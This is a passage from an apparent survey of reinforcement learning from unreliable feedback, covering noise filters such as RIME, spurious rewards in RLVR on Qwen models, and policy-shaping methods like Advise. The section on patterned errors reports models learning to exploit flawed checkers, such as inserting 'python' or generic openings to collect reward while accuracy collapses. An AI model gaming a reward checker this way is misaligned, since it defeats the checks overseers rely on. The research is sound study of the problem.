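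Random flips of 10% do this much harm even though they leave the sign of every gap intact. Intact signs help when an agent gets many answers to the same question, but these agents have a small budget (2,000 comparisons in one of the four-legged experiments) and rarely see the same pair twice. A large neural network can also memorise individual answers, including the wrong ones.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the timing of this memorisation to filter out mistakes. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer to which the half-trained reward model gives a very low probability is probably wrong. If the model gives the left door an 80% chance of winning, the answer "left" has a loss of $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ and the answer "right" has a loss of $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. RIME trains on answers whose loss is below one threshold, reverses those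 above a second, higher threshold, and ignores the rest. The lower threshold depends on the largest recent loss among trusted answers and is looser early in training, when a high loss may only mean that the agent has reached unfamiliar situations.

This kind of filter depends on a well-initialized reward model, because one that starts with the wrong pattern will reject correct answers. RIME therefore first trains the reward model to predict a bonus for visiting new states. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks with scripted teachers, at error rates including 30%, and report that it significantly outperformed earlier methods.

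All these errors were random flips. If most answers come from people who share the false belief about the doors, "right" becomes the general pattern. RIME would then treat a correct answer from a better-informed person as noise, and might reverse it. Later tests support this concern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, cites a study in which the errors depended on features of the behaviour being compared. In some settings such errors significantly degraded a leading noise-robust method, and a method with no explicit noise filter often did better.

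Real raters disagree more often than a 10% flip rate would suggest. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every disagreement came from independent random flips of one true answer, each rater would be flipping about 16% of the time. But some of the disagreement must reflect close calls and differences of taste, and the agreement rate doesn't reveal mistakes that raters share. Where a true answer exists, checking labels against it measures errors more directly. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on individual steps in mathematical solutions, are wrong.

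### Language models and meaningless rewards

Language models can learn mathematics without a person rating each answer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. People still write the program and the key, and the model has no other objective, so mistakes in either affect training in the same way as a mistaken verdict on the doors.

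A common training method is GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and the learner scores each answer against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If a coin toss decides each reward, $A_i$ is zero on average for every answer, so one would expect the model to learn nothing.

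Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five different rewards and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. It solved 49.4% of them before training.

| Reward | An answer earned 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matched the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matched the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
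| Incorrect | it matched a wrong answer that had won such a vote | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contained a boxed expression | 13.8 |

The same meaningless rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Even for Qwen, much of the effect disappeared on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training data ended. Rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

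Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the Qwen model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then predicted the output, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. The researchers then made the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python. Without any training, this raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, the Qwen model stopped improving. The incorrect reward still worked on MATH-500 under that restriction, so code cannot be the whole explanation. Many of the wrong labels were close to the true answer, so the incorrect reward may have favoured mostly sound reasoning.

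To explain why coin tosses should favour an existing habit, Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of each token, or piece of text. With the usual setting, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value does not improve the training objective any further. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. The limit therefore never restrains tokens that are already very likely, and random updates can drift in their favour.

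Wu and colleagues accept that mechanism but argue that it mainly brings out memorised answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's reproduction rate was zero. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained on those. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed performance.

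They also found that the starting score in such experiments can be too low. The official chat format greatly lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, so part of the apparent gain from training only made up for that drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations. They argued that training should at least beat simple prompting before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

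Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than the clipped part. Their runs often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Shao and colleagues had found no consistent gain without clipping. Chen and colleagues also saw gains outside the Qwen-Math family. The score of one Llama model, trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training, but then its updates grew out of control and its performance collapsed.

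Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, random rewards divert an average of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ of the credit that correct answers should have received. In a group of 16, this average is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 3 when either 12 or 4 are, so it does not by itself favour strong models. Chen and colleagues add that wrong answers are rewarded less often when the model is strong. The formula also equals all the credit that correct rewards would have supplied. The argument can help explain why a strong model's training is steadier, but not why the model improves.

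A newer experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trains on. The researchers used two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of general pre-training and the other slightly later, after some training on more selective data. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. When the earlier version had written the training answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Since both versions received the same random rewards, the difference between their gains had to come from what each could already do. Leaked answers are also an unlikely explanation because the test problems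 were synthetic.

The spread between runs matters as much as the averages. In the group with an average gain of 4.5 points, the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, so most of the other runs must have gained little or got worse. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding of instability without reliable gains. Coin tosses change the model at random, and some of those changes happen to strengthen a useful skill. Picking out the 80% run requires a test scored against the right answers.

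### When the errors follow a pattern

Most practical rewards are partly right, and here the distinction between random and systematic error predicts the results well. In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi describe a checker by the probability $\rho^+$ that it accepts a wrong answer and the probability $\rho^-$ that it rejects a correct one. If errors are otherwise random, they multiply the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers by

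$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

This quantity also appears in the denominator of Wang, Liu and Li's correction. Learning slows as $J$ falls, stops when $J$ is 0 and reverses when $J$ is negative.

Some models still learn well when $J$ is low. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4, and in another study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The Qwen result also comes from a benchmark that the related Qwen2.5-Math model had partly memorised, so it may overstate how harmless random errors are.

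Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage at a lower rate, if the model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker made this mistake only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the trick earned too little reward compared with solving the problem. In another study, the judge was a language model that tended to accept answers with a generic opening. By the end of training, 94.26% of outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

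A model cannot exploit every systematic error in this way. When researchers replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's own typical mistakes, accuracy fell gradually, by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Only rechecking the labels helped. Corrections based on error rates failed even when the researchers supplied the true rates, because the errors depended on the question and not just on whether an answer was correct.

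Such errors can build up when a model supplies its own labels. In Shao and colleagues' majority-vote experiment, the labels came from the untrained model and stayed fixed. If the model instead keeps voting as it learns, a popular wrong answer is rewarded, becomes more common and wins later votes by larger margins. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that performance under this kind of training first improved and then fell sharply, while the labels grew steadily less accurate. Hiding the wrong labels from the learner kept performance stable. In one run described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward the model received kept rising. Another study prevented the collapse by adding correct labels for 20% of the problems, but only when the researchers targeted particular problems rather than choosing them at random.

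## Right-or-wrong feedback with a consistency parameter

An agent can also keep its task reward and treat a person's verdicts as evidence about which action is best. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) designed Advise, an algorithm for teachers who label an action "right" or "wrong" just after the agent takes it. Advise never converts a label into reward, so the agent gains nothing by walking in circles to collect praise. It estimates how likely each action is to be the best, given how often the teacher errs, and combines that estimate with what the agent has learned from the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes policy shaping as guidance on the policy, separate from methods that add to the task reward and from TAMER, which replaces that reward.

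Advise needs the teacher's consistency, $C$, and the designer has to supply it. Learning $C$ during training came later.

### From labels to a policy

For every action in every state, Advise keeps a count $\Delta$, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Before any labels arrive, it gives the action an even chance of being good. If the action is good, each label is "right" with probability $C$ and "wrong" with probability $1-C$, and if the action is bad, these probabilities swap. One "right" and one "wrong" therefore cancel out, and Bayes' rule gives

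$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

Suppose the mistaken person in the two-door task has labelled the right-hand door "right" three times. At $C = 0.8$, the formula gives $0.512/(0.512 + 0.008) = 0.985$. At $C = 0.55$, the same three labels give only 0.646. At $C = 0.5$ the result is always one half, and below that each "right" label lowers it.

This formula judges each action alone. Griffith and colleagues added the assumption that the person has exactly one best action in mind, so that "right" for one door also counts against the other. The feedback policy then becomes

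$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}} \propto \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_{s,a}},$$

where the last step drops a factor that all the actions share. Each net "right" label multiplies an action's odds by $C/(1-C)$, which is 4 at $C = 0.8$ and about 1.2 at $C = 0.55$.

The choice of formula affects how much harm a mistake can do. If nobody has labelled the left door, the first formula leaves it at 0.5, so the odds favouring the right door can't exceed 2 to 1, however many labels it gets. Under the second formula, three labels on the right door make the odds 64 to 1.

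Advise then multiplies the feedback policy by $\pi_R$, the policy learned from task reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a) \times \pi_F(s,a).$$

Griffith and colleagues obtained $\pi_R$ from Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. The agent estimates the probability that each action is best by drawing many samples from these distributions and counting how often that action has the highest value. Multiplying $\pi_R$ by the probabilities inferred from the teacher's labels is the correct way to combine them if the two sources of evidence are independent. Where the teacher has given no labels, or where $C$ is close to 0.5, the product is almost the same as $\pi_R$ and the agent relies on its own experience.

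### Ten labels from one false belief

After ten "right" labels at $C = 0.8$, the odds for the right door are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. These odds are too high because the mistaken person made one judgement and repeated it, rather than making ten separate judgements, each with its own 20% chance of error.

A teacher might hold the correct belief in 80% of states and a false one in the rest, and repeat the same verdict every time a state recurs. This teacher's average consistency is 0.8. Ten identical labels in one state are no better evidence than the first, so the chance that they are correct is still 0.8, but Advise calculates it as 0.999999.

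Griffith and colleagues stated the assumption behind this arithmetic, which is that the teacher knows the right answer and errors arise between what the teacher means and what the agent receives. They concluded that with enough time and any $C$ other than 0.5, the labels should carry enough information for the agent to choose the optimal policy with certainty. If the teacher holds a false belief, the accumulating labels make the feedback policy certain of the wrong door.

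The other factor in the product, which comes from the Q-values, can still outweigh mistaken labels. Labels never enter the Q-values, so an agent that has explored both doors still values the left at 10 and the other at 2. If it uses softmax, those values favour the left door by $e^8$, or 2,981 to 1. Three mistaken labels favour the other door by only 64 to 1, so the agent still goes left 98% of the time. The other door becomes more likely at the sixth mistaken label, because $4^6$ is 4,096. At $C = 0.55$ it would take 40.

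Bayesian Q-learning has no fixed limit of this kind. As the agent gains experience of both doors, $\pi_R$ approaches certainty about the left one and can keep up with a growing number of labels. But the labels also affect which door the agent tries. Suppose a softmax agent starts with every value at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, happens to go right on its first trip, and receives a label on every visit. The prize has not yet affected the door's value, so at $C = 0.8$ the single label makes the odds of going right again 4 to 1. If the agent keeps going right, the odds rise to about 26 to 1 on the third visit and 174 to 1 on the fourth. Multiplying the probabilities for all the visits gives a probability of about 77% that the agent never tries the left door.

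One referee in the NIPS reviews of *Policy Shaping* raised a related worry about how Advise would cope with a teacher who deliberately stops approving of what earned approval before. Animal trainers do this when they build up a new behaviour in stages. To teach a rat to pull a chain, they first reward it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise would only guide exploration. The agent learns the task's own values at the same time, and those values should produce the right behaviour once the feedback subsides.

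That reply is correct about the values, but the algorithm's label counts don't shrink over time. If the person stops after ten labels, $\Delta$ stays at 10. Advise has nothing like the fading weight that Behboudian and colleagues used in PIES. A designer could get the same protection by discarding the labels after training and running the agent on its Q-values alone, provided the agent had tried the left door often enough to learn its value.

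### Two other ways to influence the choice

Advise had two close competitors, both of which came from work on combining TAMER with a task reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone let a model of human feedback, $\hat H$, influence the agent's choices without changing what it learned from the task. *Action Biasing* adds the predicted feedback to the Q-values at the moment of choice:

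$$a = \arg\max_a\big[\,Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat H(s,a)\,\big].$$

*Control Sharing* takes the action from the human model with probability $\beta$ and otherwise from the learner. In both methods, $\beta$ shrinks over time, so the task reward ultimately determines the agent's behavior.

If the mistaken person's approval of the right door counts as 9 and $\beta$ is 1, Action Biasing scores the right door at $2 + 9 = 11$ and the left at 10, so the agent goes right. Once $\beta$ drops below 8/9, an agent that knows both prizes goes left. Under Control Sharing with $\beta$ at 0.9, the same agent would go right on nine visits in ten.

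Knox and Stone compared these with plain reward shaping on two standard tasks, cart-pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill. People had given the feedback beforehand, to train the models. Action Biasing and Control Sharing beat both the unaided learner and the human model alone in total reward and final performance. Reward shaping made no significant difference in cart-pole, even at its best setting. The methods performed better the more directly the feedback influenced the choice of action, and worse the more it interfered with the values the agent was learning.

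### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with all three methods in two small games. Their Pac-Man had a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and a win was worth 500 points. In Frogger, the agent had to cross a four-by-four grid past two cars and two water hazards. A person had marked the best action in every state, and a program used these marks to label the agent's moves. The researchers varied the consistency $C$ and the probability $L$ that a move received a label.

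The scores below measure total reward over 300 games as a share of the maximum possible, with the unaided learner at 0. The first number in each cell is for Pac-Man and the second for Frogger.

| Method | Ideal ($L=1$, $C=1$) | Inconsistent ($L=1$, $C=0.55$) | Infrequent ($L=0.1$, $C=1$) | Moderate ($L=0.5$, $C=0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
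| Action Biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control Sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

(The original table, which Griffith and colleagues repeated in a shorter version of the paper, appears to print the values of $L$ and $C$ for the two middle conditions the wrong way round. The text and the learning curves of both the full paper and the conference's own copy give the settings shown here.)

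At $C = 0.55$ the labels are barely better than coin tosses, and Advise correctly gave them almost no weight. Control Sharing did terribly in Pac-Man, and its settings help explain why. In this version, the probability of handing over control rose to 1 after a single label and the label's influence faded slowly, so the agent was following nearly random instructions.

Advise was not always best, and with moderate feedback in Pac-Man it scored 0.13 to Action Biasing's 0.25. Griffith and colleagues partly attribute this to frequent feedback, which kept Action Biasing's excessive reliance on the teacher from doing harm and gave the agent an extra push towards the goal. In the inconsistent condition, Advise had the advantage of receiving the true value of $C$, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with a perfect teacher.

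The researchers tested how much those settings mattered by changing the reward that Action Biasing assigns to a label. In Pac-Man, an agent using a reward of 1,000 beat the unaided learner with moderate feedback but did far worse than it with inconsistent feedback, where the best value was 0. So the designer also has to adjust Action Biasing to the teacher's reliability, but through three parameters that depend on the game as well. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars and 33,360 states, without changing any settings, Advise still helped. The other three methods had almost no effect, because their influence faded long before the agent had learned the larger game.

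Reward shaping caused loops here too. In Frogger, rare or inconsistent feedback could trap the agent in a loop forever unless each label was worth no more than 1 point, so the researchers had to use that value. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came close and drove it off. Griffith and colleagues warned that this makes the reward-shaping scores misleading, since they might have been much lower in a game without a ghost to break the loops.

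All of these errors were random, so we learn little from the experiments about the mistaken person in the hall. Researchers still test this way. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) controls its simulated adviser with two parameters, frequency and accuracy. Advise is also still in use, and *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on it.

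### When the estimate of C is wrong

A designer rarely knows how consistent a real teacher is, so Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong estimates. The simulated teacher labelled half the moves with a true consistency of 0.8, and Advise assumed 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. At 0.55, it learned about as fast as the unaided agent because it ignored most of the feedback. At 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value.

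The second formula suggests why complete trust in a teacher who is wrong one time in five can help. As $C$ approaches 1, the agent takes whichever action has the highest count. If the teacher mistakenly labels a bad action "right", the agent repeats it, and the next few labels will probably be "wrong" and lower its count. The agent therefore recovers quickly from overconfidence when labels are frequent and errors are random. Griffith and colleagues cautioned that overestimating $C$ can still lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when labels are rare, and recommended the closest value above the true one.

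This recommendation is riskier when the person holds a false belief, because they never give the label that would lower the count, and a higher $C$ means that fewer labels are enough to mislead the agent. For the softmax agent that knows both prizes, the right door becomes the more likely choice after six labels at 0.8, but after only three at 0.95. Even for random errors, the good result at 1.0 came from a teacher whose true consistency was fairly close to the estimate. In the same small Pac-Man game, *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) fixed the estimate at 0.8 for teachers with a range of true consistencies and found that a wrong value severely hurt performance.

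### Labels for states that never recur

Counting labels works only if the agent returns to exactly the same state. A robot arm with continuously varying joint angles almost never does. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, therefore trained a neural network to predict from the state whether each action is good. If the network gives an action probability $y$ of being good, then the probability of seeing a "right" label is

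$$y\,C + (1-y)(1-C).$$

At $C = 0.75$, even an action the network rates as certainly bad has a 25% chance of being labeled "right", so one such label is weaker evidence that the rating is wrong.

Even with this correction, the network might still fit the wrong labels, so Wei and colleagues also restricted its output to a band around 0.5 that narrowed during training. The feedback therefore lost influence over time, unlike the counts in Advise.

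They tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. A program flipped a share of the labels at random, and the learner knew the true rate. The researchers averaged the results over 100 random settings of the other parameters, on the grounds that repeatedly asking people for feedback to tune a system is impractical. The overall training score was 16% above that of an agent without feedback when all the labels were correct, 4% above it when 75% were correct and 2% below it when 60% were. Only the 16% gain was statistically significant. A competing method that, like TAMER, treats labels as quantities to predict scored 6% below the unaided agent when 60% of the labels were correct, which was a significant loss. An agent that knew $C$ avoided most of the harm of bad labels but gained little from them.

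### Twenty-six human teachers

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with people. Their 26 volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised giving feedback. They then judged recorded games on two boards, pressing one button for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to respond. The researchers used the first formula, which treats each action separately, with $C$ set to 0.7 for everyone. They gave each person's feedback to a new Q-learning agent before it began to play.

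Every agent eventually mastered these boards, with or without help, so Cederborg and colleagues scored the average quality of play over 1,000 training games. For comparison, they built an oracle, a simulated teacher that had learned one winning policy. It approved of moves that matched the policy and disapproved of others, but gave no feedback on moves it had not met while learning. They expected people to do worse than the oracle.

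| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People's labels improved the score by 36 points on the first board and 59 on the second, while the oracle's labels improved it by 18 on each. The reported margins of error are small, about 1 point and 4 points for people without special instructions. But they are calculated as if the 30 training runs from each person's labels were separate samples, so they understate the uncertainty from having only 26 teachers.

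Cederborg and colleagues found that some of the oracle's labels were clearly bad. The oracle marked moves that led to a win as wrong simply because its own policy would have won a different way. Its labels were still useful overall because they were correct when only one move would escape the ghost. The researchers suggested that people did better because they recognised several ways of winning.

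The oracle was thus making systematic errors, the same ones in the same states every time, and policy shaping still gained something from its feedback. This is encouraging, but the errors were mild. They steered the agent from one winning route to another, whereas the person in the two-door task steers it to a worse prize. The labels also stayed fixed during training, so new labels could not reinforce a mistake as the agent played.

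Whether approving every good route helps depends on the task. *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) compared a teacher that approved all optimal actions with teachers that approved only one route. In a grid with a safe route and an equally short one beside deadly pits, the one-route teachers did better. Even with the teacher that favoured the dangerous route, the agent performed near-optimally by about game 109, compared with about game 177 when the teacher approved both routes. Wrongly condemning one good route did no lasting harm and left the agent with less to explore.

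The order reversed when the agent started each game in a random place on a larger grid with pits. It then needed to know what to do everywhere, and the teacher that accepted all good actions was among the best. Pac-Man is probably closer to this case, because the ghost turns at random and can force the agent off its planned route. If so, Cederborg and colleagues' explanation is plausible for their game, but it isn't a general reason to prefer people to an oracle. People also don't all approve of every good route. In *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies*, Sahni and colleagues found that 60% of participants preferred to discourage the agent from the riskier of two optimal routes.

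### What silence means

People in the Pac-Man study gave no feedback on about 30% of moves. Advise ignores these moves because silence leaves $\Delta$ unchanged. Cederborg and colleagues tried counting silence as approval or disapproval, using labels from people who had been given no instructions about silence. Counting it as approval improved learning, significantly so on the second board.

They also tried to control what people meant by silence. After the first round, they told half the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Participants then judged mirror images of the games they had already seen. The first instruction lowered the scores on both boards to about the oracle's level, perhaps because people stopped labelling moves they approved of. The second instruction made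 little difference. The agent learned better when it took silence to mean "good", even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "bad".

The recorded games contained better moves than random play would, and Cederborg and colleagues found that labelling every recorded move "good" worked significantly better than labelling every one "bad". An agent that counts silence as approval is therefore partly imitating decent play. It would benefit even if the silence meant nothing, so its improvement is not enough to show that people are silent when they are satisfied.

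A larger body of evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to run towards the side of the screen a rat was coming from. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, people usually rewarded correct moves but did not usually respond to incorrect ones. In another 93, they usually responded to both. In only six did they usually punish incorrect moves but not usually respond to correct ones. Some of the volunteers had been recruited from dog-training groups, which favour rewards over punishment. Paid online workers responded to both correct and incorrect moves in about 86% of their sessions.

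Their model of a teacher has three numbers. The teacher misjudges a move with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent after a move that seems correct with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one that seems incorrect with probability $\mu^-$. The chance of silence is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^- \ \text{after a correct move}, \qquad \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^- \ \text{after an incorrect one}.$$

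For a teacher who mostly gives rewards, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a mistake. Silence is about six times as likely after a mistake, so the agent should treat it as a fairly reliable "wrong". For a teacher who mostly punishes, the two probabilities swap and silence becomes a fairly reliable "right". If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are equal, silence carries no information, and ignoring it, as Advise does, is correct.

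Loftin and colleagues also measured how often people's explicit labels were wrong. The average was 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the online studies, well below the 30% that Cederborg and colleagues assumed. But watching which way a dog runs is much easier than judging a move in Pac-Man, so these figures are probably near the low end. Some errors were slips. One participant reported mixing up the buttons at first, a kind of random error that Advise can average out.

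Misreading silence did more damage than these slips. In a simulated 15-by-15 grid, a learner that correctly assumed its teacher mostly gave rewards identified the intended behaviour after 65 steps on average, while one that ignored silence needed 153. A learner that assumed the teacher mostly punished failed to learn the behaviour in most runs, because it took the silence after each mistake as approval. A learner can avoid this by inferring the teacher's habit from situations where explicit labels have already shown which action is correct. A learner that did so needed 69 steps in the simulation. With human teachers, it learned the complete behaviour in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the learner that ignored silence.

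## Estimating how reliable a teacher is

Designers rarely know the consistency $C$ that Advise requires, and they can't determine it from the labels alone. Suppose a teacher in the two-door task labels the right-hand door "right" nine times and "wrong" once. If that door is the better one, the probability of those ten labels is $C^9(1-C)$, which peaks at $C = 0.9$. If the left door is better, the probability is $(1-C)^9\,C$, which peaks at $C = 0.1$ and reaches the same maximum. The labels therefore fit a teacher who is right 90% of the time as well as one who is wrong 90% of the time. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because every label is equally probable under both explanations.

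Wei and colleagues used the formula $yC + (1-y)(1-C)$ for the probability of a "right" label. It has the same symmetry, since replacing $y$ with $1-y$ and $C$ with $1-C$ leaves it unchanged. A network trained to learn both $y$ and $C$ from labels could converge to either solution.

If exactly one action is best, having more than two actions makes it a little easier to detect a teacher who reverses every verdict. With seven actions, a reliable teacher approves of one and rejects six, while a teacher who reverses every verdict approves of six and rejects one. But a teacher with a false belief about which action is best also approves of one and rejects six, and so looks perfectly reliable.

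A designer can break the tie by assuming that $C$ is above 0.5, which is sensible for most teachers but wrong for the mistaken person in the hall. Adding teachers shows who agrees with whom, but reversing every teacher's consistency along with the policy still leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the designer has to assume that most of the teachers are right. Task reward is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Wei and colleagues describe two early methods that relied on it. Sridharan (2011) weighted a policy learned from a person by how well it agreed with several policies learned from task reward, and Lin and colleagues (2017) adjusted the chance of following advice based on how well it matched what the agent had learned.

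### Eight trainers at once

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez extended Advise in this direction in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*. For each action in each state, their learner computes $P_1$, the probability that the action is the best one, by combining the policy learned from task reward with the teacher's labels, weighted by the current estimate of $C$. The probability that it isn't the best is $P_0 = 1 - P_1$. If the action has $h^+$ "right" labels and $h^-$ "wrong" ones, the new estimate is the share of labels that were probably correct:

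$$C_{s,a} \leftarrow \frac{P_1\,h^+ + P_0\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}.$$

The learner then recomputes $P_1$ with the new estimate and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. (This is a form of the expectation–maximisation algorithm.)

Suppose the right door has ten "right" labels and the estimate starts at 0.5, where labels carry no weight. If the agent knows both prizes and uses softmax, it gives the right door a probability of 0.0003. The estimate drops to 0.0003 and then towards 0, and the agent correctly concludes that the teacher is wrong about this door. But if the agent has only gone right, it might value that door at 2 and the left door at 0. It then gives the right door a probability of 0.88, and the estimate climbs towards 1. If the two values are equal, the estimate stays at 0.5.

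The learner combines these local estimates into one number per teacher:

$$C \leftarrow C + \frac{\lambda_{s,a}}{\lambda_{s,a} + \lambda}\,\big(C_{s,a} - C\big).$$

The weight $\lambda_{s,a}$ is the number of labels in that state multiplied by the sum of the state's absolute Q-values, which roughly measures how much the agent has learned about the state. The total weight of earlier estimates, $\lambda$, shrinks by 2% at each update so that $C$ can still change if the teacher does.

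To use several teachers, the learner multiplies their feedback policies together. A net "right" label multiplies an action's odds by 4 if the teacher's consistency is 0.8, and by one quarter if it is 0.2. A learner that knows these consistencies can therefore treat "wrong" from the second teacher the same way as "right" from the first.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in the five-by-five Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose consistencies were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer labelled a fifth of the moves. All eight estimates, averaged across 200 repetitions, converged to the true values over 2,000 games. The agent learned faster than both an unaided Q-learner and a version that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. The information lost by that assumption can be calculated. If each trainer labels a good action once, the true consistencies give typical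 odds of about 71 to 1 that the action is good (averaging on a logarithmic scale), while assuming 0.8 for everyone gives about 3 to 1.

With a single trainer, consistencies of 0.2 and 0.8 led to very similar learning. The trainers below 0.5 were "adversarial" only in that most of their labels were wrong, since every error was random. The experiment didn't include a trainer who labels honestly until the agent trusts them and then misleads it.

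### Learners without an estimate

A learner that gives every label full weight can do worse than one with no teacher. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) simulated a teacher who labelled every move in an object-sorting task and a maze. They then flipped some of the labels at random. The learner used the labels to adjust its preferences among actions, without allowing for the teacher's reliability. The table shows the 99th percentile of the number of steps needed to master each task, over 1,000 training sessions.

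| Task and source of learning | No errors | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, labels only | 503 | 892 | 4,065 | Failed |
| Sorting, labels and task reward | 503 | 859 | 4,184 | Failed |
| Maze, labels only | 393 | 871 | 5,681 | Failed |
| Maze, labels and task reward | 393 | 729 | 5,163 | Failed |

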